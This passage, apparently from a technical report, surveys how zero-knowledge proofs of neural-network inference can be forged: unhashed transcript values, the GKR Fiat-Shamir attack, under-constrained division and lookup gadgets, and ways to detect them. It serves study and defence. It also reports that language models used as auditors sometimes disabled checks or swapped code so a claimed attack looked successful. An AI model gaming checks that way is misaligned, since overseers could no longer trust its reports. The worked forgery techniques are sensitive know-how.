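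Jolt Atlas appeared in February 2026, four months after the fix to Jolt. Benno and colleagues write that they inherit Jolt's arrangement of sumchecks "almost verbatim", in which the result of one sumcheck becomes a claim in the next. Jolt had failed to hash such claims. In describing the architecture, they don't specify which version of Jolt they started from. They also describe DeepProve as based on Ceno, which had the fault until March 2026. That doesn't prove that DeepProve has the fault too, since proving a network's layers takes different code from proving a processor's memory.

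OtterSec did not test any machine-learning tool, and nobody appears to have published a forged proof of inference for one. This is only mildly reassuring, because the fault causes no errors in normal use and could go unnoticed. Anyone who relies on such a tool should ask its developers which version of the proof system it contains and whether someone has checked its transcript. The fault doesn't arise in zkLLM as its designers describe it, because the verifier draws the challenges itself.

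Adding the missing values to the hash fixes the flaw but also changes the challenges, so the corrected verifier rejects earlier proofs, whether they were honest or not. A developer who had published a benchmark score with proofs from a faulty version would have to prove the whole test again.

### False proofs when everything is hashed

In January 2025, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov showed how to prove false statements with a standard system based on GKR, even though the system hashes the circuit, the statement and all the messages. GKR is a protocol that checks a circuit from its output back to its input.

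The attack exploits the security proofs' assumption that the hash function behaves like a *random oracle*, an imaginary function that returns a fresh random number for every new input. A proof circuit can include a copy of a real hash function, which is a short program, but it could not contain a random oracle, which has no short description. Researchers had known since the early 2000s that this difference could make the Fiat-Shamir transform insecure, but their examples were protocols designed to fail.

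At the start of GKR, the verifier turns the claimed outputs into a polynomial and evaluates it at a challenge *r*. A false output gets through if its polynomial has the same value at *r* as the polynomial of the real output. From then on, the prover is defending a true claim and can follow the rules. With a random *r* in a large field, this practically never happens. The attacker therefore builds a circuit that computes *r* itself:

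1. The circuit repeats the hashing that will produce the challenge *r*.
2. It outputs the two numbers *r* and *r* − 1.
3. The attacker claims that the output was (0, 0). This is false for every possible witness, because the two outputs always differ.

If the hash is 53, the real outputs are 53 and 52. The polynomial that equals 53 at *t* = 0 and 52 at *t* = 1 is 53 − *t*, which is zero at *t* = 53. The polynomial for the claimed output (0, 0) is zero everywhere. The two polynomials agree at the challenge, *t* = 53, so the verifier accepts.

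The hash covers a short digest of the circuit. The circuit can't contain this digest as a constant, because adding it would change the digest. Khovratovich and colleagues instead supply the digest as part of the witness. The forged proof then always passes on the first attempt.

The attack also relies on the prover not having to commit to every intermediate value, which is GKR's main advantage. In a system that commits to all of them, the commitment would include the number 53. The challenge is computed by hashing the commitment, so the attacker would need to know the challenge before computing it.

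### Why the attacker needs a special circuit

Only an attacker would have a use for a circuit that outputs its own challenge. Khovratovich and colleagues' second construction turns any ordinary circuit that meets a minor condition on witness size into a new one that computes exactly the same function. The verifier accepts a proof that the new circuit gives a false output on a particular input, both chosen by the attacker.

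The altered circuit contains a switch that picks the attacker's output if two internal numbers are equal and the correct output if they differ by 1. The circuit always makes them differ by 1, so it always gives the correct answer. In the forged proof, the attacker claims that both numbers were zero. The circuit computes the numbers so that this false claim agrees with their real values at the challenge point. Testing the circuit on any number of inputs would not reveal the switch. Someone would have to inspect how the circuit does its calculation, and an attacker could disguise that.

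The attacker therefore has to persuade the verifier to accept a circuit that the attacker prepared. The attack does not appear possible with very simple circuits in a standard form, such as those that only multiply a list of numbers in a lookup argument. However, the verifier cannot rule out the attack just by refusing circuits that contain the hash function. A general-purpose circuit that runs whatever program is in the witness may be harmless in itself, but the attacker can put the hash function in that program.

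Khovratovich and colleagues suggest remedies that all aim to make the circuit too weak to compute the hash. Designers can use a hash function that needs more consecutive steps than the circuit has layers, limit the number of layers, or require the prover to commit to some intermediate values. The three researchers know of no attack on systems with these protections but leave open whether such systems are secure. After they informed Polyhedra, the company added protections of this kind to Expander. Ten months later, OtterSec reported a much simpler flaw in the same system, the omission of the public input.

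### How practical is the attack?

The paper's subtitle includes the phrase "practical attacks", but the cryptographer Matthew Green is less sure that the attack is practical. On his blog, Cryptography Engineering, he describes it as "real (albeit wildly contrived)" in *How to prove false statements? (Part 1)*. In *How to prove false statements? (Part 3)*, he says he is disappointed that a simplified version proves only a useless statement about a silly circuit, but warns that weaknesses that seem useless sometimes become serious.

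Khovratovich and colleagues give two replies to the objection that the counterexample is artificial. First, a proof system is supposed to be sound for every circuit, so one counterexample is enough to show that it isn't. Second, circuits that contain the hash function are common, because some systems use one proof to verify another and must repeat the verifier's hashing inside a circuit. Cryptography Engineering makes the same point and adds that nobody can prove such nested systems secure in the random oracle model, because a circuit in that model can't contain the hash function.

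For a customer of a model service, values left out of the hash are a more immediate danger than the GKR attack. This flaw affected ordinary circuits in released software, and a cheating prover could exploit it alone. The GKR attack matters mainly if the provider also supplies the proof circuit. A customer can reduce that risk by generating the circuit from the published architecture with a compiler the provider does not control.

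The provider might still choose the architecture. Neither Khovratovich and colleagues nor Green examine this case, since their work contains no neural networks. In principle, a network can compute any logical function. If *a* and *b* are bits, ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1) is 1 only when both are 1, and combinations of such steps can compute a hash. A deep enough network with suitable private weights would resemble the general-purpose circuit that runs a program supplied in its witness.

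But the published attack would be hard to fit into such a network. With the usual gadgets for ReLU and rescaling, the prover has to commit to binary digits or remainders before it gets the challenge. Those values would depend on the hash that the network was computing, which brings back the circular dependency that the attacker has to avoid. This protection resembles the remedy of committing to some intermediate values, and neither has a security proof.

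## How does a missing constraint let a false output pass?

A prover can prove a false output if the programmer left a constraint out of the proof circuit, even when the transcript is complete and the challenges are unpredictable. Such a circuit is called *under-constrained*. A proof shows only that the prover knows values that satisfy the circuit's equations. When an equation is missing, more sets of values satisfy the rest, so the proof shows less than the programmer intended.

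A missing constraint causes no visible problem in normal use. The ordinary proving software fills in the witness by running the network, so its values would satisfy the missing constraint anyway, and every honest proof verifies with the right output. A cheating prover changes only the part of the software that fills in the witness. The forged proof then passes every time, whatever the field size or number of challenges, because the witness satisfies all the remaining equations. The verifier cannot notice an odd value in the witness because, as Xue and colleagues point out, it sees only the proof.

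### One neuron with a faulty remainder check

In the earlier example, the circuit checked the division of the neuron's weighted sum, 72, by 16. It required that 72 = 16*q* + *r* and that *r* be between 0 and 15. The correct output was *q* = 4, with a remainder of *r* = 8.

Suppose the programmer mistakenly requires the remainder to be less than the sum, 72, instead of less than 16. Then 72 = 3 × 16 + 24 also passes, with an output of 3, which stands for 0.1875 instead of 0.25. Remainders of 40 and 56 also pass, giving outputs of 2 and 1.

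This fault lets the prover lower a positive output but not raise it. An output of 5 would need a remainder of −8, which the field represents as *p* − 8, far larger than 72. Lowering outputs is still often enough to change the model's answer. An image classifier, for example, picks the category with the highest score, so a prover can make any category with a positive score win by lowering the others.

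With no check on the remainder at all, the prover can choose any quotient and set *r* = 72 − 16*q*. For an output of 100, the remainder is −1,528. Only the separate check on the quotient, which must be between −128 and 127, still limits the prover:

| Remainders allowed | Outputs accepted for a sum of 72 | Outputs accepted for a sum of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 (correct) | 4 | 5 |
| 0 to 16 | 4 | 4 or 5 |
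| 0 to one less than the sum | 1 to 4 | 1 to 5 |
| any | −128 to 127 | −128 to 127 |

The check on the quotient matters just as much. In the field with 101 elements, the quotient 23 and the remainder 7 also satisfy 16*q* + *r* = 72, because 16 × 23 + 7 = 375, which leaves 72 after division by 101. The remainder is within its proper range, but the output is 23 instead of 4. To exclude such solutions, the designer has to restrict the quotient to values small enough that 16*q* + *r* never wraps around.

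### Wrong or missing bounds: Polygon zkEVM and Brevis

Polygon zkEVM, a system that runs blockchain transactions and proves to Ethereum that it ran them correctly, had a fault that let a prover give wrong answers to division problems. According to the auditing firm Zokyo, its division routine required the remainder to be smaller than the dividend instead of the divisor. A prover could therefore claim that 101 divided by 10 is 9 with a remainder of 11. The developers fixed the fault by comparing the remainder with the divisor.

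Polygon Labs' own summary of its security reviews, *Polygon zkEVM* (2023), reports ten critical faults, all fixed before the system launched in March 2023. It does not describe the division fault, so the details here depend on Zokyo's account.

In a neural network, the same kind of gadget rescales the result of every weighted sum. Average pooling, which replaces a patch of an image with its mean, and layer normalisation also need division.

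Zellic's *Unconstrained arithmetic operations* describes a division check with no bounds in Brevis, a toolkit for writing proof circuits. Brevis checked only that the dividend equalled the quotient times the divisor plus the remainder. Its function for the mean of a list used this division and ignored the remainder, so a prover could set the mean to any number. The circuit did not check the square root at all. Layer normalisation needs both a mean and a square root, so a prover could have chosen the normalised values in a circuit that used these two functions. Brevis has since fixed both.

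Wraparound also caused a fault in a circuit for Ethereum programs shared by two teams, PSE and Scroll. According to a catalogue of past faults on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source projects, the circuit's gadget for calculating remainders did its arithmetic modulo 2^256 without preventing overflow. It accepted the false claim that 2^255 is divisible by 3, with a quotient of 2^255, because three times 2^255 is 2^256 + 2^255 and the gadget dropped the 2^256. The fix was a constraint that keeps the quotient times the divisor plus the remainder below 2^256.

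### A missing equality: RISC Zero

A circuit can check that every operation was computed correctly without checking that each one used the right numbers. In the PLONKish table for the neuron, a copy constraint linked the cell that held the sum, 72, to the cell that the next row divided by 16. Without that constraint, the prover could write 160 in the second cell. Since 160 = 10 × 16 + 0, every gate and range check would accept the output 10.

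The zkVM RISC Zero lacked a constraint of roughly this kind in 2025. Many processor instructions read two numbers from *registers*, the processor's small storage cells, and write a result to a third. OSV's *zkVM Underconstrained Vulnerability* (2025), which reproduces the developers' advisory, explains that a prover could make the virtual processor treat the first input register as holding the same value as the second. The fault affected every three-register instruction in versions 2.0.0 to 2.0.2.

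In *Circuit Breaker*, Tkachov gives the example of 7 divided by 5. The remainder is 2, but the faulty version would accept a proof that it is 0. The processor gets 0 if it uses the same number twice, since any number divided by itself leaves no remainder. Tkachov also writes that a prover could have proved any result, such as 50,000. The advisory does not support this for a single division, because using the same number twice can produce only 0.

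The OSV entry rates the fault's severity as low, at 2.7 out of 10. The developers rated it critical, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-52484* (2025), and paid a reward to Christoph Hochrainer, who found it. The developers' rating is a better guide for anyone who relies on proofs, because the fault let false statements pass. They released a corrected version, 2.1.0, and disabled the affected verifiers on blockchains.

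Anyone who ran a neural network inside one of the faulty versions would have been directly exposed, because ordinary additions and multiplications also use three registers. A circuit built specially for neural networks needs similar equality constraints wherever one layer passes its results to the next. For example, language models usually add the input of a block of layers to the block's output. If a prover could use the input for both terms, the sum would no longer depend on what the block calculated.

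The Ethereum circuit of PSE and Scroll had a similar gap in its gadget for shifting binary digits. The gadget stored the size of the shift in one variable and a copy of its lowest byte in another, but no constraint forced the copy to match. A prover who was supposed to shift 2 left by one place, giving 4, could shift it by two places and prove that the result was 8. Shifting a binary number four places to the right divides it by 16, so a network that rescales this way needs the same constraint.

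GCVE's *RISC Zero Underconstrained Vulnerability* (2025) reports that RISC Zero's circuit also accepted two results for some signed divisions, only one of them correct, and did not properly constrain division by zero. Version 2.2.0 fixed both problems in August 2025. Layer normalisation adds a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. But if the constant is 0.00001 and the scale is 65,536, the scaled constant is about 0.66, and rounding down turns it into 0. A layer whose values were all equal would then divide by zero.

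### A false table entry: Plonky2

Lookups avoid complicated equations, but they depend on their tables being correct. Plonky2, a general toolkit for proofs, processes table entries in groups of 26. According to the project's advisory, quoted in GitLab's *CVE-2025-24802* (2025), version 1.0.0 filled the gaps with zeros if the last group was not full. This added the pair (0, 0) to the table, so a prover could claim that *f*(0) = 0 for any function *f*.

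The advisory's example is a circuit that outputs *x* + *f*(*x*), where a table defines *f*(*x*) = 100 − *x*. The answer should be 100 for every *x*, but a prover could choose *x* = 0, use the false entry *f*(0) = 0 and prove that the answer is 0. Version 1.0.1 fills the gaps with a pair already in the table. Users of the old version could protect themselves by repeating entries until the table's length was divisible by 26, which means adding four entries to a table of 256.

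Neural networks use such tables for activation functions and for the exponentials in softmax. The false pair would not matter for ReLU, GELU or tanh, which are 0 at 0, but it would matter for the sigmoid, which is 0.5 at 0, and for exp, which is 1 at 0. The usual table sizes are powers of two, which are never divisible by 26, so they do not prevent the problem.

The earlier softmax example shows what a prover could do with the false entry. It had two words with the scores 2 and 1, and their correct weights were 0.731 and 0.269. The prover subtracts a number of its choice from both scores, looks up the exponential of each digit and multiplies the results. The circuit then checks that the weights add up to 1. If the tables contain the false pair (0, 0), the prover can subtract 2:

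1. The first score becomes 0. Both its digits are 0, and the genuine entry exp(0) = 1 gives it a weight of 1 × 1 = 1.
2. The second score becomes −1, with the digits 1 and 0. The prover uses the genuine entry for the 1 and the false entry for the 0, so the weight is 0.368 × 0 = 0.
3. The weights are 1 and 0, which add up to 1, so the check passes.

The second word no longer affects the output. This example combines zkLLM's softmax method with Plonky2's fault, though zkLLM does not use Plonky2.

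### The 2024 survey

Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, collected 141 security faults that came to light between 2018 and 2024 in *SNARKs*, short proofs that need no live exchange between prover and verifier. Audit reports supplied 101 of the faults, software projects' bug trackers 24, and separate disclosures 16. The proof circuits themselves accounted for 99 faults. Of these, 95 were missing or inadequate constraints, which made up 67% of the whole collection. Of the other four circuit faults, one was an overly strict constraint and three were errors in calculating the witness.

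Chaliasos and colleagues sorted the 99 circuit faults by cause:

| Cause | Faults |
|---|---|
| Ordinary program logic wrongly translated into constraints | 34 |
| No constraints on a circuit's inputs | 25 |
| Value calculated but never constrained | 14 |
| Circuit reused where its assumptions do not hold | 9 |
| Overflow and other errors of field arithmetic | 8 |
| Other causes | 9 |

One wrong symbol can leave out a constraint. In Circom, a language for writing circuits, `=` only assigns a value, while `<==` also adds a constraint. The Ecosyste.ms catalogue describes a hash circuit in a widely used Circom library that used `=` for its final output, which let a prover claim any hash. The private-payment service Tornado Cash used this circuit, so an attacker could have withdrawn other people's money.

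The survey does not show how common such faults are per circuit, because it includes only faults that somebody found and published. It also probably undercounts circuits that are too strict, because Chaliasos and colleagues filtered out bugs that were not security problems, and developers tend to notice quickly when honest proofs fail. They mainly examined blockchains, payment services and general circuit tools, not neural networks, but one of those tools was Halo2, on which ezkl and zkml are built. zkSecurity has since opened a public catalogue of circuit faults, many of which readers can reproduce.

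### Why neural networks are exposed

Wrongly translated logic, the largest group in the survey, arises when circuits lack a native version of an operation that programmers take for granted. Chaliasos and colleagues give the example of fixed-point arithmetic, which every quantised network uses.

A compiler also reuses the same few gadgets, so even a tiny fault in one can add up. Xue and colleagues note that a machine-learning circuit can contain hundreds of copies of one gadget template, each with the template's faults. zkSecurity's audit of Lighter, a blockchain trading platform, found a division function that allowed the remainder to equal the divisor. In the example network, this fault would let a prover lower an output by one unit, but only if the sum is an exact multiple of 16. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, about 256 sums would meet that condition. Suppose a neuron in the next layer gives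 half of those outputs a weight of 8 and the other half a weight of −8. The prover lowers only the 128 outputs with negative weights, which raises the neuron's sum by 1,024. After rescaling, its output is 64 units, or 4.0, too high. At a scale of 65,536, hardly any sums would be exact multiples, so the fault would be almost harmless.

Large tables are another weak point, since nobody can check 65,536 entries by eye. An auditor has to recompute the table independently and compare it with the one in the finished circuit, including any padding.

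Gadgets may also depend on one another's checks. In ezkl, for example, an activation relies on the rescaling gadget before it to limit its input, which is sound as long as that gadget is there. If a later version of the compiler reordered the operations, the activation's input might be unchecked. The 25 faults from missing input constraints include cases like this, where a programmer left out a check to save work and expected another part of the system to do it.

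The designer has to set a limit on how large the intermediate values can get, often by running the network on sample inputs and recording the largest values. If the circuit doesn't enforce this limit, an unusual input can push a sum past it. The sum then wraps around, and the proof certifies the wrong result.

### What limits the damage

A neighbouring gadget sometimes rejects a false value that a faulty one allows. If the rescaling gadget does not bound the quotient but the next operation looks it up in a table from −128 to 127, a wrapped-around value will usually fail the lookup. The lookup does not catch a false value within that range, such as 3 when the correct quotient is 4, because both are in the table.

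Blockchain projects often limit who may create proofs. Verichains' *Discovering and Fixing a Critical Vulnerability in Polygon zkEVM* describes another critical fault in that system, fixed in December 2023, that only a dishonest "Trusted Aggregator" could have exploited. Chaliasos and colleagues say such restrictions can reduce the risk, although the authorised prover can still cheat. They are useless for a paid model service, because the only prover is the provider, the party the proof is supposed to guard against.

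A forged proof takes as long to make as an honest one, so the provider saves money only if customers contest few answers. It can send everyone answers from a cheap model. When a customer asks for a proof, it can run the expensive model and use the missing constraint to force the last layer to output the answer it sent earlier. The audits described earlier assume that a provider cannot prove a false answer, but with an under-constrained circuit, the provider could pass any number of complete audits.

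Chaliasos and colleagues knew of no publicly disclosed malicious attack on a SNARK system when they wrote, and many of the faults they collected had no working demonstration. But they warn that an attack can be hard to detect when the system hides the witness.

### When honest inputs cannot be proved

An *over-constrained* circuit has the opposite fault and rejects some values from a correct run. This doesn't let a false output pass, but it violates completeness because some true outputs fail too. Constraints that are merely redundant slow the prover down but don't reject any correct values.

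Limits that a developer takes from sample inputs can easily make an honest proof impossible. If the example neuron receives the inputs 25 and 0, its weighted sum is 8 × 400 = 3,200 and its output should be 200, which stands for 12.5. The circuit accepts outputs only up to 127, so no honest proof exists. If the samples did not include such an input, the developer may learn of the problem only when a customer sends one.

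In the escrow protocol of Kang and colleagues, a malicious customer could search for inputs that break the circuit and make the provider lose its deposit. Excusing the provider for such failures would give a dishonest provider an easy way to avoid an audit. A developer reporting benchmark scores might drop the questions for which it cannot produce a proof, and the published score would then be for an easier test.

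One solution is to replace every output above 127 with 127, as long as the circuit contains constraints for this step. Every input then has a provable output, but the proved network differs from the original on extreme inputs. Alternatively, the circuit can output a warning that a value was out of range, and the provider can prove the warning. Wider limits make failures rarer but require larger tables or more bits.

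Repairing an under-constrained circuit can also make it too strict. The correct whole-number square root *s* of a number *a* satisfies *s*² ≤ *a* < (*s* + 1)². Zellic's recommendation for Brevis gives the upper limit as (*s* − 1)², probably by mistake. No positive *s* can pass that check, so a circuit that used it would reject every square root except that of 0.

### Documented faults in machine-learning tools

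The Polygon, RISC Zero and Plonky2 faults all come from general proof systems. The public evidence about neural network compilers is much less specific. ezkl's *Security*, an undated documentation page, acknowledges that an under-constrained circuit could fool the verifier. It says that ezkl has not been audited, but the tool may have been audited since the page was written. The page asks users to report soundness problems but does not list any. ezkl's developers expect a compiler to eventually be less prone to such faults than hand-written circuits, but they note that ezkl is still under active development.

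Xue and colleagues analysed circuits from both ezkl and zkml, but they cite exploits in other deployed systems as evidence that missing constraints are a real danger. Neither source describes anyone proving a false output with either compiler. A project's bug tracker might still list such a fault without a formal advisory, as was the case for some of the faults in the 2024 survey.

The lack of published cases is weak evidence that the tools are safe. Blockchain projects pay for audits and offer rewards for finding faults because a single false proof can cost them large sums, and 86 of the 99 circuit faults in the survey came from audit reports. A machine-learning tool that few outsiders have examined would have few known faults even if its circuits had many.

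## How are faulty circuits found, and can a circuit be made smaller safely?

Developers normally test a proof circuit by making honest proofs and confirming that the verifier accepts them. These tests cannot reveal a missing constraint, because honest proofs pass with or without it.

Even a test with an invalid value can mislead. Trail of Bits' *A deep dive into Axiom’s Halo2 circuits* describes a function that should have kept an integer below a limit. The programmer had written the limit as a debug assertion, which runs only in test builds, instead of a constraint. A developer who tried a larger number would have seen the program stop and might have concluded that the circuit rejected it. A dishonest prover could still have used that number in a proof, although Axiom happened to use the function in a way that prevented an attack.

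### Manual audits

Axiom used Halo2, the proof system behind ezkl and zkml, to build circuits for reading Ethereum's history. Trail of Bits reviewed them twice in 2023 and found 35 security issues, four of which were severe faults that affected soundness. In one of the four, a typing error made an equality check compare the first value with itself, so it accepted any pair.

Another fault let a prover avoid selecting any item from a list. To select an item, the circuit used a second list of zeros with a single 1 at the item's position. For example, multiplying (0, 1, 0) by the items 12, 40 and 7 and adding the results gives 40, the second item. But the circuit also accepted a list of all zeros, which gives 0. If a language-model circuit used this method to look up the row of numbers that represents each word, a prover could replace any word's row with zeros.

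The reviewers did most of this work by reading code, because few tools support Halo2. They keep their own notes on its pitfalls. For example, one Halo2 function only fills in a cell, while two others with almost the same name also constrain it. The reason a programmer could safely leave out a check may be spread over a dozen files. After finding a fault, the reviewers used Semgrep, which searches code for patterns, to look for others like it.

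A human auditor can compare a circuit with what the programmer intended, which an automatic tool can do only if someone first writes the intention down. But an audit covers one version of the code, and no auditor can promise to have found every fault.

### The audit record of ezkl

Public sources are inconsistent about whether ezkl has been audited. Trail of Bits' catalogue entry *Zkonduit EZKL* (2025) lists a security review for Zkonduit, the company behind ezkl, with 11 weeks of effort and the date March 2025. According to Zkonduit's *EZKL*, the project's main page, the audit covered version 21.0.0. A copy of ezkl's documentation from July 2026 still described the tool as unaudited, so the documentation is evidently out of date.

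The project page links to the full report, but neither that page nor the catalogue entry gives any findings, and several searches did not find them elsewhere. It therefore remains unclear here how many soundness faults there were and whether Zkonduit fixed them all. Anyone who relies on ezkl should read the full report and ask what has changed since version 21.0.0.

### Altered witnesses and reference implementations

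A tester can also act as a dishonest prover. Cantina's *The 2026 Guide to Securing ZKPs* advises auditors to construct invalid witnesses and to treat any that passes verification as a soundness incident.

To test a range check, the tester has to choose false values that satisfy the circuit's other constraints. The faulty neuron described earlier, whose remainder check had the wrong limit, accepted the quotient 3 with the remainder 24. A tester who changes only the quotient breaks the equation 72 = 16*q* + *r*, so the circuit rejects the witness even if the range check is faulty. Random changes to both values would almost never satisfy the equation in a large field. A useful test therefore changes one value and calculates the others from it.

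A circuit that accepts a witness with a wrong output is faulty, and that witness is a working attack. If the circuit rejects every altered witness, the tester knows only that those particular attacks failed.

To recognise a wrong output, the tester needs a reference implementation, a separate program that computes the same network. The original model is a poor choice because Zkonduit warns that quantisation can make the outputs of Python and ezkl differ slightly, so the comparison needs a tolerance, which can hide errors. For the example neuron, the exact output is 0.275 and the circuit gives 4, which stands for 0.25. A tolerance of 0.1 would also accept the wrong output 3, which stands for 0.1875. A reference program that uses the same integers and rounding rule as the circuit gives exactly 4, so the tester can treat any other number as an error.

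With honest witnesses, such a comparison can reveal wrong table entries, wrong rounding and sums that wrap around. It can't reveal a missing constraint unless the tester alters the witness.

### Static analysis

Static analysis examines a circuit without running it. The Halo2 analyzer, one of the tools Xue and colleagues review, flags unused gates and columns, as well as cells that the program fills in but never constrains.

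Most of these tools look for known patterns, which makes them fast but limits what they find. *zkFuzz* (2025), which presents a testing framework for circuits, criticises them for missing deeper errors in a circuit's meaning. The neuron with the wrong limit is an example, since its remainder has a range check and every cell is constrained. Auditors therefore use static analysis to supplement other methods. Veridise (2026), for instance, combines manual review with its own tools, Vanguard for static analysis and Picus for formal verification.

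### Proving that the output is unique

A stronger method is to prove that the inputs and weights determine the output. If two witnesses contain the same inputs and weights but different outputs, the circuit is under-constrained.

For the neuron, the proof is short. Suppose two witnesses have the same weighted sum but different pairs of quotient and remainder, (*q*, *r*) and (*q*′, *r*′). Then

> 16(*q* − *q*′) = *r*′ − *r*

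Both remainders lie between 0 and 15, so the right side lies between −15 and 15. The only multiple of 16 in that interval is 0, so the quotients are equal. This argument treats field elements as ordinary integers. That is valid here if the prime is larger than 4,095, because the two sides differ by at most 4,095 when the quotients are between −128 and 127. The argument fails in the field with 101 elements, where both 4 and the quotient 23 from the earlier example pass.

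Pailoor, Chen and colleagues automate this kind of reasoning in *Automated Detection of Under-Constrained Circuits in Zero-Knowledge Proofs*. Their tool, QED2, first works out which values follow directly from others that are already fixed. It passes the harder cases to an *SMT solver*, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of equations and inequalities or proves that none exist. For the faulty remainder check, a solver could return the pairs (4, 8) and (3, 24), which together demonstrate the fault. QED2 found faults in Circom code already in use.

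A circuit can pass a uniqueness test and still give wrong outputs. A circuit that always outputs 0 passes, as does one with a single wrong entry in its GELU table. Proving that a circuit is correct requires a precise specification of the intended network and a proof that the circuit matches it.

Some good circuits would also fail a strict uniqueness test. zkLLM's softmax only requires the weights in a row to add to 1 within a tolerance, so more than one set of weights may pass. The designer then has to prove a limit on how far the possible outputs can differ.

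Size is another obstacle, because a solver may be able to check a single gadget but not a network with millions of constraints. Developers can verify each gadget separately, but they must also show that the finished circuit gives every gadget the kind of input it was verified for.

### AI systems that found soundness faults

In 2026, two firms reported that AI systems had found soundness faults in general proof software. *Finding a vulnerability in Starknet’s zero-knowledge proof system with our AI auditor* (Sun, 2026) describes how Axiom's system examined stwo-cairo, the software that proves the transactions of Starknet, a blockchain that held about $400 million in user assets.

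Axiom gave the AI system only a general instruction to investigate the code. Several agents proposed possible faults, discarded false alarms and tried to build working attacks for the rest. They had access to a database of real faults and false alarms from Axiom's own reviews. They found that one of the lookup argument's totals was missing from the transcript, a fault much like the one OtterSec had found in Nexus. The system then forged a proof of an incorrect multiplication, and both unmodified verifiers accepted it. Axiom reported the fault on 5 June 2026, and stwo-cairo's developers fixed it. Only Starknet's authorised prover could have exploited it.

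Sun at first wrote that an external audit by zkSecurity had missed the fault, but corrected this in August. The version that zkSecurity audited in July 2025 included the total in the transcript. A programmer accidentally removed it in June 2026 while reorganising the code. The developers had also formally verified some of their circuits, but a proof about circuits does not cover what the verifier hashes. Axiom's system found the error within days, so the strongest argument for such tools may be that they can check every change.

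zkSecurity's *AI meets Cryptography 2* reports a fault in OpenVM, Axiom's own zkVM, which zkSecurity's AI auditor zkao found after more than nine and a half hours of scanning. It was in a library for *pairings*, calculations on elliptic curves that many verifiers use for their final check. The full calculation is slow, so the library used a shortcut. The prover supplied two numbers *c* and *u*, and the program checked that *f* × *u* equalled a certain power of *c*, where *f* is the value under test. The shortcut is sound only if *u* belongs to a restricted set, and the program did not check this.

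A prover could therefore set *c* = 1 and *u* = 1/*f*, which satisfies the equation for any *f*. For example, in the field with 101 elements, *f* = 7 passes with *u* = 29, because 7 × 29 = 203, which is 1 more than 2 × 101. OpenVM 1.6.0 fixed the fault, which affected only programs that used this library. An ordinary neural network running in OpenVM was therefore not exposed, but a program that combines many proofs into one, as a developer might do for a benchmark score, could have been.

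Before using zkao, zkSecurity had scanned OpenVM with two generations of general-purpose language models. The models rated several findings as critical or high, but none was exploitable. Asking a model to demonstrate its finding was also unreliable, because the models sometimes disabled checks or replaced parts of the program to make an attack appear to work. People at zkSecurity confirmed the OpenVM fault. A forged proof that an unmodified verifier accepts, as in Axiom's case, is much better evidence of a fault than a model's severity rating.

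Neither firm reports how many known faults its system misses, and zkSecurity sells zkao as a product. Both cases concern general proof software, and neither account mentions scanning a neural network compiler.

### When is it safe to remove a check?

Xue and colleagues study the opposite problem, circuits with more checks than they need. ezkl and zkml build a circuit from gadgets, many of which contain checks that neighbouring gadgets make unnecessary. Removing these checks can speed up the prover, but removing a necessary check makes it possible to forge proofs.

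Removal is safe if every witness that satisfies the remaining constraints also satisfies the removed ones. The smaller circuit then accepts exactly the same witnesses as the original. It isn't enough to test each check separately, as a circuit with three constraints shows:

> *x* + *y* = 10
>
> 0 ≤ *x* ≤ 10
>
> 0 ≤ *y* ≤ 10

If a circuit enforces *x* + *y* = 10 and checks that *x* and *y* each lie between 0 and 10, either range check can be removed safely because the other one implies it. But if both are removed, the circuit accepts *x* = −5 and *y* = 15. Similar pairs of checks occur in the division gadgets of real circuits and between neighbouring layers.

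An SMT solver can in principle decide exactly which checks are safe to remove. Xue and colleagues ran one on five small circuits, with a 24-hour limit for each. It finished only the smallest, which had 116 constraints, and took 11.4 hours. Their own three-stage tool found the same removals in 0.06 seconds.

In **abstract interpretation**, the tool first records an interval of possible values for each variable, any binary digits that are certain, and the value itself if the variable is a constant. Almost everything is unknown at the start. The tool then uses each constraint to narrow the intervals of its variables, and repeats this until nothing changes. In the example neuron, the checks on *q* and *r* imply that the sum 16*q* + *r* lies between −2,048 and 2,047. A separate check that the sum lies between −4,096 and 4,095 would therefore be a candidate for removal.

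Information can travel in any direction through the circuit, so a check in a later layer can make one in an earlier layer redundant. If a calculation could wrap around the field, the tool discards the conclusion.

**The provenance graph.** The tool next builds a graph that records every way it has found to derive each fact, connecting the fact to the constraints and other facts that support it. In the example with *x* and *y*, the fact *x* ≤ 10 has two derivations. One uses the range check on *x*. The other combines *x* + *y* = 10 with *y* ≥ 0, which comes from the range check on *y*.

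**Removal with a cycle test.** The tool takes the candidates one at a time, temporarily disables each, and looks for another derivation of the facts it enforced:

1. It disables the check on *x*. The sum and the check on *y* still give 0 ≤ *x* ≤ 10, so it removes the check for good.
2. It disables the check on *y*. To derive *y* ≤ 10 from the sum, it needs *x* ≥ 0.
3. The only remaining derivation of *x* ≥ 0 uses the sum and *y* ≤ 10, the fact it is trying to derive. The argument is circular, so the tool restores the check on *y*.

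A different order would remove the check on *y* and keep the one on *x*. The order affects how many checks the tool removes but not whether the removals are safe. If the tool can't find another derivation, it keeps the check, so it may leave some redundant checks.

### Results on ezkl and zkml circuits

Xue and colleagues tested seven types of network, six with both compilers and one with ezkl alone. Across the 13 circuits, the tool removed 25.5% of the constraints on average and at most 48.7%. Proving time fell by 33.4% on average and at most 72.8%. The largest circuit had 25.3 million constraints. Five of the results show how much they vary:

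| Network and compiler | Constraints | Removed | Reduction in proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, zkml | 76,100 | 48.7% | 43.7% |
| LeNet-5, zkml | 338,100 | 31.7% | 41.2% |
| BERT-tiny, ezkl | 10.2 million | 24.9% | 72.8% |
| MobileNet-v2, ezkl | 25.3 million | 22.8% | 4.1% |
| GRU, ezkl | 12.8 million | 12.1% | 1.1% |

LSTM and GRU networks process text one step at a time, repeating the same gadgets and their redundant checks at each step. In the zkml version of the LSTM, the tool removed 11,200 constraints from division gadgets alone.

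The share of constraints removed is a poor predictor of the time saved, because a Halo2 prover's work depends mainly on the number of columns and distinct lookups. For BERT-tiny, a small language model, removing constraints emptied 38% of the private columns, and proving time fell from 4,783 seconds to about 1,300. For MobileNet-v2, removing a similar share of constraints left most columns in use.

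In a separate comparison on five smaller circuits, existing tools that simplify circuits removed at most 0.4% of the constraints. These tools look for duplicate or inactive constraints, but most of the redundant constraints here are active and appear only once. Nobody has yet tried the method on a large language model, because the prover would need too much memory. Some of the zkml networks in the test were smaller than the published versions, which did not fit into 768 GiB of memory.

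### What supports the claim of safety

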